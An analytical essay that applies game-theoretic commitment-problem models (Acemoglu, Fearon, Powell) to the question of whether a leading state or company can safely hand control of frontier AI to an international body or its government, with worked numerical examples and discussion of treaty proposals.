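# Why a body that receives control of advanced AI cannot credibly promise to protect the actor that handed it over

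## What is handed over, and what the new controller would have to promise

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States, build the world's most capable AI systems. Many researchers and some governments think a race to build stronger ones is dangerous for everybody, and some of them want international control of the technology. Under any such plan, the country or company that is ahead would have to give up its advantage first and then rely on promises it would have little power to enforce. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking its promise and nobody can stop it.

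*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the Oxford research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty under which the United States and eight other countries (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a single organisation. The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would need the organisation's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations. The organisation would own the models it made. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half abroad, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for them.

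The United States would get much in return, including 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone and to block major ones, which need two thirds. But access to the models would not depend on vote share. The plan would encrypt them and give each of the nine founding members part of the key, and any six members could together unlock them. Six of America's eight partners could therefore open the models without it. Its majority on the board would protect it only as long as the partners respected the board's decisions.

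A handover is a transfer of effective control over frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, from a leader (the state or company that holds the advantage) to a recipient (the body, coalition or government that controls the AI afterwards). Current diplomacy is far from this. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and for governments to explore an international body that would set and enforce standards, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) pointed out that the United States and China were not among them. The two may have had different reasons, since the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need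 for global controls, while China did not oppose oversight within the UN.

### The parts of control

Control over a frontier model has several parts, and a leader could give up one and keep the rest.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Because a file is easy to copy, a leader that gives its weights to someone else still has them unless it deletes its own copy or accepts a lock on it. Forethought's encryption scheme is such a lock, since no member could use the models alone.

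Chips, by contrast, are physically located in a country, and whoever commands the police and soldiers there can seize them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, so any handover of computing power would be mostly an American one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a plan that starts from the hardware, would delay the creation of AI far more capable than humans until people can build it safely, and it discusses how to locate existing chips.

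Staff knowledge is the hardest part to transfer. It is perhaps also the easiest to take back, since engineers who have trained one frontier model can train another if somebody gives them chips. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is an early proposal for a research body under a treaty, which would gather some of this knowledge in a multinational team vetted for expertise, conflicts of interest and security.

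The leader would also hand over the right to decide what to train, whom to serve and when to stop. A leader can lose this right and keep everything else, as happened to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that on June 12 the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on June 30, and Anthropic kept its weights and its engineers throughout those 18 days.

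These differences matter because what a leader keeps determines its fallback, meaning what it can secure for itself if the other side breaks the deal. A state that has signed away only the right to decide can take that right back by disobeying. If it has also shipped its chips abroad and deleted its model weights, it has to rebuild, and the recipient can see it rebuilding.

### Who might receive it

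One candidate is a body that states create by treaty. *Taking control* (2023) goes furthest with this idea. Its consortium would be the only AGI project in the world and would also have to stop anyone else from illegally developing advanced AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the idea of such a monopoly back to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

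The recipient could also be a coalition of countries that used to be behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized "bridge powers" could build frontier models together, which would make them the leader's competitors but would not yet give them control of its AI. Forethought proposes that a group of democracies organise first and then bargain with Washington. The threats it lists for them include withholding chips and chipmaking machines, supplying China instead, and barring their citizens from American AI projects. Forethought suggests that such threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan asks little of the United States. Still, a leader that agreed under this kind of pressure would be entrusting its future to the states that had threatened it.

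A company would most likely hand control to its own government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) observes that a government starts with far more hard power than any company, and can monitor a company and seize it by force if it becomes too powerful. A company may therefore never get to negotiate. The Trump administration spent two months in mid-2026 restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did so with few rules and little transparency. Unlike a state facing a treaty body, however, a company can turn to courts with authority over both parties. Rasser calls the June order's legal basis unsettled, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over the order within two weeks.

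Many proposals for international control do not involve a handover. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for an international body to coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow them "when needed", Semafor reported. The companies would still own and run their models. Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A, the subject of *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, deliberately avoids a common controller, so neither side has to trust a single body that holds everything. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. If the deal collapsed, each side could either use kill switches to destroy the computing power its rival had built since the deal began, or destroy new data centres that the rival had agreed to build in third countries.

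### Three harms

A leader that does hand over may fear three things from the recipient.

Redistribution means the recipient takes gains the leader was due to keep and gives them to others. Forethought's treaty, for example, is an interim arrangement, which the members must replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The partners might then propose cutting the American share from 52% to 20%. The United States could vote against this, but its other options would depend on who actually held the chips and the keys by then.

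The recipient might punish the leader for what it did before the handover, or for having led at all. For example, a new authority might prosecute a company's executives for training runs that were legal at the time. Punishment can be hard to tell from ordinary regulation. Three months before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models. Rasser writes that some would call the order retaliation, but his argument does not depend on that, and he accepts that the government's technical case may have been sound. A leader that gives up control would face the same ambiguity, and the recipient would not have to explain its actions.

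Exclusion shuts the leader out of the technology or out of decisions about it. Under Forethought's draft, countries that are "not in good standing" lose access to the organisation's models and all AI-related trade. The forum that Altman proposed in July 2026 would likewise make AI available to nations and companies that take part and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He wants the United States to lead it, but if others came to run such a forum, they could apply the same rule to the United States. Exclusion is probably the worst of the three for a leader, because after redistribution or a fine it could still use AI to help it recover.

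### Two promises in opposite directions

Whether the leader can safely hand over power depends on the recipient's promise to protect the leader afterward. People easily confuse this with the leader's promise not to abuse its power while it keeps it, which also comes up in debates about AI and trust but doesn't affect whether a handover is safe for the leader.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it alone acquired very powerful AI, could convince other countries that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival. They call a commitment credible if adversaries believe that the country will uphold it. In game theory, a credible promise is one that its maker will still have reason to keep when the time comes, which gives others a reason to believe it. Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first is the power shift, a change in what each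 side could win by force or pressure. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously stronger. The second, which they call type shift, is a change in who decides for a state or in what those people want, so the government that has to keep the promise may not resemble the one that made it. They conclude that credible restraint would be difficult if everyone were certain that the United States was about to dominate, and more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

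*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example of the same promise. Before anyone knows who will reach superintelligence first, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's later power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. They might therefore agree that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has an incentive to do so.

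The recipient's promise faces both obstacles too, and here the handover itself causes the power shift. In some ways the leader is worse off than the countries Patell and Guest want to reassure. Those countries keep their armies, in some cases their nuclear weapons, and the hope of catching up, so American restraint might only have to last until they do. A leader that hands over to a body with a monopoly on frontier AI cannot lawfully try to catch up, so the promise has to hold for as long as the body exists. If the recipient is a new treaty body, it does not yet exist when the founding states make the promise it must keep.

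The safeguards in Forethought's plan focus on the leader's promise. The note presents the kill switches and split encryption as protection against defection by the United States, for instance if it seized the data centres after AGI arrived. *AGI and World Government* adds that countries outside the project should get credible reassurances about their sovereignty. These worries about a dominant member are sensible, but each safeguard that stops the United States from breaking the deal also weakens its fallback if the others break it.

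### Fear, greed and other reasons to refuse

A leader may refuse a handover out of fear or greed. The motive is fear if the leader would accept the same terms from a recipient that was certain to keep its promise. It is greed if the leader would refuse even fair terms that were certain to be kept, because it wants more or wants control for itself.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that keeping control is worth 60 to the leader, a handover with the promise kept is worth 80, and a handover with the promise broken is worth 10. If the leader believes the promise will hold with probability *p*, it expects 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from the handover, which exceeds 60 only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A leader that puts the probability at one half refuses because it fears the promise will be broken, and a guarantee that raised *p* above 5/7 would change its answer. Now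 suppose the terms are fair, but a handover with the promise kept is worth only 50 to the leader. No guarantee can help then, because the leader would refuse even if it were certain the recipient would keep the promise.

Game theorists similarly distinguish two kinds of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it knows the other will hold back, whereas in a trust dilemma, each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it would be so dangerous for everyone in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. In the situation it labels "Preemption", fear of the rival's first move outweighs fear of catastrophe, and a race is the only stable outcome. In both papers, each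 rival decides whether to race and neither gives its AI to the other, so the results do not apply directly to a handover.

*AGI and World Government* judges a global democracy over AI unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up a lot of power. A state may resist giving up power because it enjoys having it, or because it trusts nothing else to protect it. These motives are hard to separate because nobody can observe what a leader would do if promises were certain to be kept.

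The original bargain may itself be unjust. Forethought admits that its small circle of founding members is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible one. If a later board widened the circle and cut the American vote, it would break the original bargain but might well be doing the right thing. An American government that foresaw this and stayed out would be afraid of a broken promise, but to the rest of the world it would look like a rich country clinging to its privileges. Financial promises raise the same problem. The Decoder reported that Anthropic is willing to pay its "fair share" if AI companies make transformative profits, which leaves open who decides what is fair. The definition of fear does not settle that question, because leaders can fear that the recipient will rewrite their bargain whether it is just or unduly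 generous, though they would have a grievance only if it was just.

A leader may refuse to hand over control even if they trust the recipient's good faith. They may doubt its competence. One of Forethought's main hesitations about an international project is that it could be bureaucratic enough to fall behind its competitors, or incompetent enough to lose control of the AI. Others worry that a rival will break its promises. NIPP (2026), an American national-security think tank, argues that AI regulations would disadvantage the United States because China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. Even a recipient that treated the United States impeccably might be unable to prevent this. And some leaders do not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science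 fiction. A government that takes that view has no reason to hand over control, however good the guarantees.

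## Why the new controller's promise is not believed: the formal argument

In the formal version of the argument, the recipient's promise fails because the handover gives the recipient a reason to break it. This is true even when both sides know everything that matters about each other, nobody lies and nobody's aims change. A leader can therefore distrust the promise without thinking badly of anyone who makes it.

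Suppose a leading country and a group of other countries can each put a number on what they expect to get from advanced AI in the long run. If the leader keeps control, it gets 70 and the others get 30. Joint control would raise the total from 100 to 130, perhaps because the two sides would stop racing each other. The others promise the leader 80 of the 130. That would leave them with 50, so both sides would be better off.

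Once the others control the AI, however, they can give the leader less than they promised. The leader could resist, for example by seizing the data centres on its territory. Suppose it would have a 0.3 chance of winning the whole 130 and would lose 5 by trying, whether or not it won. Resisting would then be worth 0.3 × 130 − 5 = 34 to it on average, so the others have no reason to give it more than 34. The leader already has 70, so it refuses to hand over the AI, and the two sides miss out on a joint gain of 30.

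### Two promises that nobody can enforce

Economists have some reason to find this surprising, because the Coase theorem holds that people with clear property rights who can bargain at no cost will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most, no matter who owned what at the start. By the same logic, a dictator whose policies keep a country poor should adopt better ones and take a share of the gains, or resign in return for a generous pension. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) asked why rulers so often do neither.

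Acemoglu starts from the fact that such bargains stretch over years and so need an enforcer, usually the state. When the state is itself a party, no higher authority can hold it to the bargain. A ruler who stays in power therefore cannot bind himself not to use it. If he gives up power instead, he loses the means to make the citizens keep paying him for having done so. Acemoglu calls this combination a "double commitment problem".

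A leader in AI is in the same position as the ruler. Others cannot rely on its promise of restraint while it keeps control, and if it hands control to them, their promise of restraint is not reliable either.

Acemoglu works this out in a model with one ruler and many identical citizens, who interact over infinitely many periods. In each period, the citizens first choose how much effort to invest and whether to work in the open market or in a less productive informal sector that the ruler cannot tax. Then the ruler sets the tax, and he can take everything the market has produced. He can also always take the country's income from natural resources, *R*.

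Citizens who expect the ruler to take everything will work informally, so he gets only *R*. Efficient market work is worth α to the citizens, net of effort costs, while informal work is worth α*b*, where *b* is a fraction below one, so the country loses α(1 − *b*) in every period.

Two bargains would recover the loss. The ruler could stay and promise to take no more than an agreed tax, or he could resign and let the citizens pay him a little more than *R* in every later period. Acemoglu proves that if either side could bind itself, the citizens would invest the efficient amount, and it would not matter who held power. If neither side can, and each always does what is best for it from that moment on, the ruler takes whatever he can reach and the citizens stay in the informal sector. He would not do better by resigning, because in the model nobody can tax the citizens after he goes, and he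 would have no way to punish them for sending him nothing.

Few real actors are that helpless after they give up power. In the example, the leader can still fight for control, so its fallback is 34 rather than zero. Political scientists who study the causes of war have worked on how much an actor can get with a partial fallback.

### What the recipient can credibly offer

War is destructive, so two states that could foresee its likely outcome would both do better to agree to similar terms without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so. One reason is secrecy, since states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. But he showed that states with no secrets from each other may also fight, because a settlement can depend on a promise that one side will later have reason to break. In his account of preventive war, a declining state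 attacks a rising one because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. The rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but it has no way to commit itself to keeping that promise.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that secrecy is a strange explanation for some conflicts. Britain, for instance, became more willing to fight Hitler in 1939 as his aims became clearer. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by secrecy. Fearon found that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and after the first few years each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Powell therefore studied bargaining in which both sides have complete information. His earlier article, *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), gave a general condition under which such bargaining fails, and covered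 revolutions, public debt and civil wars as well as wars between states.

Two players, 1 and 2, divide a stream of benefits, which Powell models as a pie of size 1 in each period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a pie in the next period, so the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). Each player can also use some form of power, such as an army, to secure a share for itself. *M*₁(*t*) is what player 1 can secure this way from time *t* onwards, and *M*₂(*t*) is the same for player 2. Using power wastes some of the benefits, so there is always a division that both players would prefer to using power. Player 1 is weak now but will be stronger in the next period.

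To stop player 2 from using its power now, player 1 must offer it at least *M*₂(*t*). Player 1 can give away the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. It can also promise shares of later pies, but player 2 will not believe any promise that would leave player 1 with less than *M*₁(*t*+1), because by then player 1 could simply take that much. The most that player 1 can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]. If *M*₂(*t*) is larger than this, player 2 uses its power. Powell rearranges the inequality into the following condition for bargaining to fail:

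δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how much player 1's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount by which the whole stream exceeds what the two players could secure separately. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

In a handover, the others are player 1 and the leader is player 2, who uses its power by keeping control. The example has no separate periods, so δ can be set to one, as Powell does when he applies the condition loosely to a one-period case. *B* is 130. Before the handover, the leader can secure 70 and the others 30, which leaves a surplus of 30. Afterward, the others would have a 0.7 chance of winning a contest. If they also lose 5 in any contest, they can secure 0.7 × 130 − 5 = 86. Their power has grown by 56, well above the surplus of 30, so the bargain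 fails.

The same figures limit what the recipient can credibly offer. It will never accept less than 86 of the 130, so the leader can get at most 44. That is 10 more than the leader's fallback, because settling avoids the loss of 10 from a contest, and a leader that bargained well might get some or all of that 10. Even if it got all of it, the leader would be giving up 70% of a total of 100 for about a third of 130.

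In some of the cases Powell covers, power shifts by itself, for instance because one economy grows faster than another. In others, which are more like a handover, states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in 1938. In later work, Fearon found that states in this position need not fight if each concession moves the balance only slightly, but Powell shows that a sudden jump can still cause war. A leader in AI also has an easier choice than a declining state, which must start a war to prevent the shift. The leader can prevent it by refusing the handover, and in the example it gives up only the 10 it might have gained. Such refusals should therefore be more common than preventive wars.

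Even if control over a decisive technology cannot be divided, the obstacle to a settlement is still a commitment problem. Fearon listed indivisible goods as a separate cause of war, though he doubted that they mattered much in practice. Powell replies that the two sides could always draw lots. If a war would give one state the prize with a probability of 0.7, a lottery with the same odds would be better for both, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the lottery would have no reason to accept the result.

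Powell questions how often the condition holds. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he notes that it requires a very large shift in power, and that states can often reduce a shift by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose office make their policies harder to reverse. A few seats can change who controls a state legislature, and the rules give a bare majority a lot of power. It is less clear what could shift power so quickly where institutions are weak. A handover of AI may be one of the clearer cases, since the parties would be moving the power on purpose. But Powell's point still partly applies, because a leader that could quickly rebuild what it gave up would face a smaller shift.

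### Why the others cannot simply pay first

The leader has 70 now but can count on only 34 after the handover, so it would need another 36 to be no worse off. The others could try to give it this before the handover, while it can still refuse, but they hold only 30. Even if they gave up all of it, the leader would end up with 64 and would still refuse. After the handover, the others could easily give the leader 36, since they would have 96 left after giving it its fallback, but they would no longer have a reason to.

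Powell calls this a kind of "liquidity constraint" and notes that access to credit or help from a third party can ease it. In the example, a lender could close the gap by advancing the missing 6, although the others would have nothing to live on until the deal paid off. The lender would also need some way to hold them to their promise that the leader lacks, or it too could not be sure of being paid.

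Whether advance payment works depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. With a fallback of 34, it would work for any leader that held 67 or less of the original 100, because the others would then hold at least as much as the leader stood to lose. A leader with 90 would stand to lose 56, and the others would have only 10 to give. So the more a country dominates AI, the less its rivals can do to buy its consent in advance.

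### How sure the leader must be

So far the promise has been worth nothing beyond the fallback. Now suppose that something makes it binding with probability *q*. A court might enforce it, for example, or the recipient's own constitution might. The leader gets 80 if the promise binds and 34 if it does not, so it accepts if

80*q* + 34(1 − *q*) ≥ 70

which means that *q* must be at least 36/46, or about 0.78. A guarantee that works three times in four is not good enough, even though the promised terms are better than what the leader has now.

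The others could try to make up for a weak guarantee by promising more. If they promised 100, the leader would need a *q* of only 36/66, or about 0.55. However, the recipient would then save 66 instead of 46 by breaking its promise. A court or a constitution that could hold the recipient to the smaller promise might not hold it to the larger one, so *q* would probably fall as the promise grew.

The leader described so far refuses out of fear, since it would accept 80 if it were certain to receive it. A leader that also valued control for its own sake, at 15, would value keeping control at 85 and would refuse 80 even if *q* were exactly one. It would give up control only for more than 85, and any such amount would be enough if it were certain to receive it.

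Whether that leader should be called greedy depends on whether 80 was a fair offer. Under the promise, the leader gets 10 of the 30 that the two sides gain together, and the others get 20. An equal split would have given the leader 85, which is exactly the amount at which this leader is indifferent.

Many leaders probably have both motives. A leader that values control at 5 would accept a certain promise of 80, but an uncertain one would need a *q* of at least 41/46, or about 0.89. If *q* were 0.85, it would refuse. It would have accepted if either it had cared only about the payoffs or the promise had been certain. The definition of fear used so far counts this refusal as fear, but the 85% guarantee was too weak only because the leader also values control. There is no correct way to assign a percentage of such a refusal to each motive.

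An experimenter can guarantee that a promise will be kept and see who still refuses the deal. That test isn't possible with a government, so we can only infer why it refuses from whether it asks for stronger guarantees or better terms.

### When reputation can replace enforcement

People keep many promises that no court would enforce, because they want to go on dealing with each other. Acemoglu allows for this in the second half of his paper, where citizens remember what the ruler has done. They work in the market as long as he sticks to the agreed tax, and if he ever takes everything, they return to the informal sector for good.

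A ruler who breaks the agreement gains one period's market output, which is worth 1 in the model when citizens invest efficiently. After that he gets only *R*. If he keeps to the agreement he can collect up to α(1 − *b*) above *R* in every period, since that is the most citizens will pay before they prefer to work informally. With δ again standing for the discount factor, the efficient outcome can last if

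1 − δ ≤ α(1 − *b*)

For example, if α is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, the right side is 0.3, and the ruler must value the next period at least 70% as much as the present one. So reputation works if rulers are patient and citizens lose a lot by leaving the market.

It works less well if the ruler may lose office. If a rival replaces him at the end of each period with probability *s*, the left side becomes 1 − δ(1 − *s*), because he discounts future benefits both for the delay and for the chance that he won't be in office to receive them. With the same numbers, a 10% chance of losing office means that δ must be at least 0.78. At 30%, no amount of patience is enough. This makes the worry about a change of type precise. A treaty body whose members hold elections every few years may break a promise even if each government keeps to its own principles, because none of them expects to be in office when the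 benefits of honesty arrive.

The threat of removal as a punishment has the opposite effect. In another version of the model, citizens can try to remove a ruler who has taken everything, and the more likely they are to succeed, the more easily he can make a believable promise. Elections therefore help only if voters punish governments for breaking this particular promise. Voters in nine countries seem unlikely to do that on behalf of a foreign power that used to dominate them.

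All of this concerns a ruler who stays in power and makes promises to citizens who can still hurt him by withdrawing their work. A ruler who has resigned has nothing to withdraw, so in Acemoglu's model he could not make the citizens pay him even if they were perfectly patient.

A leader that has handed over its AI might keep something the recipient needs, such as its engineers. Suppose that the numbers in the example are yearly amounts, that the leader's help is worth *k* a year to the recipient, and, for simplicity, that the fallback stays at 34. A recipient that keeps its promise has 50 a year. If it breaks the promise and pays only the fallback, it has 96 in the first year and 96 − *k* in each later year, because the leader has withdrawn its help. The recipient then keeps its promise only if δ*k* is at least 46. With δ at 0.9, *k* must be at least about 51, or nearly two fifths of everything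 the joint project produces.

If *k* is zero, patience does not help, since the recipient saves 46 in every future year by breaking its promise. This is the main difference between a one-off, lasting shift of power and ordinary repeated dealing. A ruler who takes everything gains once and loses in every later year, whereas a recipient that cheats the former leader can save every year. The leader's contribution is also likely to shrink. Engineers are very valuable to a recipient that has just taken over somebody else's models, but probably much less so once it has trained its own staff or its AI can do their work.

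The leader would also have to carry out its threat. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, examine a similar difficulty in war. Of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, 67 ended before either side had won a total military victory, which would be hard to explain if a large shift of power always made settlement impossible. In their model, such shifts are necessary for war but not sufficient. Peace holds if each side can threaten to impose large enough costs on an attacker, but the threat is weak because both sides know that both would rather settle early than fight for long. A leader that withdrew its engineers would be under the same pressure. If the recipient offered it 40 a year to send them back, the leader would be tempted to accept, since 40 is more than 34. The recipient could count on that when deciding whether to break the promise.

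Acemoglu (2026), in the MIT lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, considers a rich elite that governs poor citizens who can only occasionally organise a revolution. While the threat lasts, the elite offers to share its income, but the citizens know that it will want to stop sharing once the threat has passed. The rarer these threats are, the less the offer is worth. The elite can credibly promise more if both sides can punish past betrayals, but only up to a limit. When it cannot credibly promise enough to prevent a revolution and repression would cost too much, it gives the citizens the vote, because formal power lasts longer than the threat of revolution.

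After a handover, the leader is in the position of those citizens. During the first year, while its own people still run the data centres, it might be able to take back its chips, so the recipient would treat it well. By the tenth year it may have lost that power, so it can't rely on a promise about how it will be treated then. The lectures also show why a recipient might seem trustworthy at first and become less so even if its leadership doesn't change.

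The same lectures give a reason to think former rulers keep more influence than the formal rules suggest. In another model, a small landowning elite loses its formal power to a much larger population and responds by spending more on informal influence. In the basic version, the extra spending fully offsets the lost formal power, so the elite is as likely as before to get the economic institutions it wants. A few large AI companies might do the same by lobbying the recipient, which would raise their fallback above what they could win in an open contest. This result weakens if the new system limits what money and connections can do, as designers of an international AI body would presumably want.

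Outsiders can punish a broken promise too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to countries racing for superintelligence, notes that a state that breaks a treaty may lose trade and allies. That threat works only while other states are strong enough for those losses to matter. According to the essay, a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and could then ignore its earlier agreements. The essay is about a country that wins the race, but a recipient with a monopoly on frontier AI might be just as hard to punish.

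Such a recipient would have little need for a good reputation in future handovers either, because no other leader would be left to persuade. A government that takes control of one company, by contrast, may still want the cooperation of that company's competitors and of firms in other industries. A coalition of countries that trade heavily with the former leader would also have something to lose if it broke its promise. Reputation can therefore better protect a company facing its own government, or a leader that hands over to its allies, than a leader facing a new world body with no other business to conduct.

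### If the joint gain is very large

Many people expect advanced AI to create enormous wealth, and a large enough joint gain would make the bargain possible, because the gain is on the right-hand side of Powell's condition. In the example, the total under joint control would have to reach 250 for the leader to get its fallback of 70 and accept, because 0.3 × 250 − 5 = 70. If the others also paid their 30 in advance, 150 would be enough.

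The leader would no longer need the recipient's promise, but the promise would be no more credible than before. If the recipient had promised the leader the same proportion of the larger total, about 154 out of 250, it would still give the leader only 70.

This solution works only if the leader keeps a real chance of winning a contest. With a 10% chance, the total would have to reach 750 for the leader to accept, and with no chance, no total would be large enough. The recipient might reduce that chance by using very capable AI to defend its position. But if the total were 1,300 and the leader could still get 70 by refusing, a 6% chance would be enough to make it accept.

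But that last assumption is doubtful. If AI makes joint control ten times as valuable, it may do the same for control by the leader alone. The leader would then compare 700 with a fallback of 0.3 × 1,300 − 5 = 385, and would refuse as before. Its decision depends on the ratio of what the two sides can produce together to what the leader can produce alone, and general abundance does not change that ratio.

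A larger total can also make betrayal more tempting. Acemoglu finds that when reputation is too weak to support the most productive outcome, ruler and citizens may still sustain a less productive one. Beyond a certain point, more production adds more to what the ruler could seize than to what the citizens are willing to pay him. He may then have to use taxes to discourage production above the level at which he would seize it. Acemoglu's model does not cover AI, but by analogy, members of an AI project might find it easier to trust each other with a moderately capable system than with one that could give any of them supreme power.

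The bargain also becomes easier if keeping control is worth less than it appears. Powell describes a second route to war, in which holding off a rival year after year uses up more resources than fighting would. Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A leader in AI could have a reason to hand over control if the race drained its resources in the same way. If staying ahead used up 20 of its 70, the leader would need a *q* of only 16/46, or about 0.35.

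The danger of a race has the same effect. Suppose the leader's race with the others could end in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, and that joint control would remove this risk. A leader that kept control would then get its 70 only if there were no catastrophe. If it put the risk at 52%, keeping control would be worth slightly less than 34, so it would hand over control without any promise. If it put the risk at 20%, it would still want a guarantee, but it would need a *q* of only 0.48, compared with 0.78 if it saw no danger.

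## Handing over in stages and keeping some power: what theory says can work

The calculations so far assume that the handover happens in a single step, after which the leader has little left to fight with. The leader could instead hand over its chips and models gradually and stop if the recipient behaved badly. It could also keep some of them permanently. How much either precaution helps depends on how quickly the leader's chance of winning a contest falls as it gives up chips and models.

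*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this problem for two states that divide territory, where more territory also makes a state stronger. In each period, state 1 demands a share *x* of the whole, and state 2 either accepts or goes to war. The function *p*(*x*) is state 1's chance of winning a war if it holds *x*. The winner keeps all the territory permanently, and both sides suffer losses from the war. New territory takes a period to add to a state's strength, so the odds in any war depend on what each side held in the previous period.

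When state 2 gives up a slice of territory, it keeps the rest in peace for another period but is weaker in the next round. If *p* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, a small slice weakens state 2 only slightly. State 1 can then always find a demand that state 2 would slightly rather accept than fight over. State 1 prefers making that demand to starting a war, because war is wasteful. The two states therefore never fight, even though state 1 cannot promise to stop asking for more.

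### Where small steps lead

Peace is not the same as safety, and state 2 may peacefully lose everything. Fearon found that this depends mainly on how steep *p* is. If *p* is a straight line with slope *b* that passes through even odds at an even division, his solution for the share that state 1 holds after *t* periods can be written as

*x*ₜ = *x*\* + *B*ᵗ(*x*₀ − *x*\*)

where *B* = *b*/(1 − δ + δ*b*) and *x*\* = ½ + *c*(1 − δ)/(1 − *b*). Here *x*₀ is the starting share, δ is the discount factor and *c* is what a war would cost state 2. When *b* is below one, *B* is also below one, so the shares approach *x*\*. When *b* is above one, they move away from it.

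Suppose a leader has handed over 60% of the world's frontier computing power and kept 40%. The recipient is state 1 and the leader is state 2. Let δ be 0.9, so that owning everything forever is worth 10, and let a fight reduce the leader's payoff by 0.2, whoever wins.

If *b* is 0.5, each percentage point of computing power changes the odds by only half a point. The recipient's share then falls from 60% to 59.5%, 59.0% and 58.5%. It is 56.3% after ten periods and slowly approaches 54%, so the leader gets a little back. If the recipient had started with 30%, its share would have risen to 32.2%, 34.2% and 36.0%, also approaching 54%. The final division slightly favours the recipient because it makes the demands.

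If *b* is 2, each point of computing power changes the odds by two points. The recipient's share now grows in small steps for fifteen periods. It goes from 60% to 60.6%, 61.3% and 62.0%, and reaches 68% after ten periods and 74% after fifteen. In the sixteenth period the leader has no chance of winning and the recipient takes 80%. In the seventeenth the recipient takes everything.

The leader's total payoff from the start is 4.3 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. It would have been 4.0 if the recipient had never changed the original division. So a leader that keeps 40% of the chips may do better or worse than it would have under that division, depending on what those chips are worth in a fight.

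When *b* is 2, the tipping point is at 48%. If the recipient had started with 45%, the leader would have gained ground instead, and the recipient would have ended up with almost nothing. Between the two cases, when *b* is exactly 1, the recipient gains only 0.2 points per period but never stops gaining, so it would take the leader's 40% in about 200 periods.

The states in Fearon's model make concessions because they fear war, whereas a leader that hands over control willingly can choose how much to offer. The model is therefore more useful for working out what happens after the handover. A leader that plans to stop after handing over 60% needs to know whether the recipient could then force it to give up more, and a promise to respect the 60% limit does not change what the recipient is able to do.

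### When one step changes everything

Fearon's peaceful result can fail if *p* jumps, so that a small piece of land can decide a war. His example is two states separated by a river, each of which can defend its own bank but could be conquered quickly if it lost that bank.

Suppose the leader has a 0.5 chance of winning a fight now, but would have only a 0.2 chance after one more concession. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 = 4.8. If it concedes, it can count on 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 = 1.8 in the next period, which is worth 1.62 today. Even if the recipient let it have everything in the current period, conceding would be worth only 2.62, so the leader does better by fighting, which is the obstacle Powell's condition describes.

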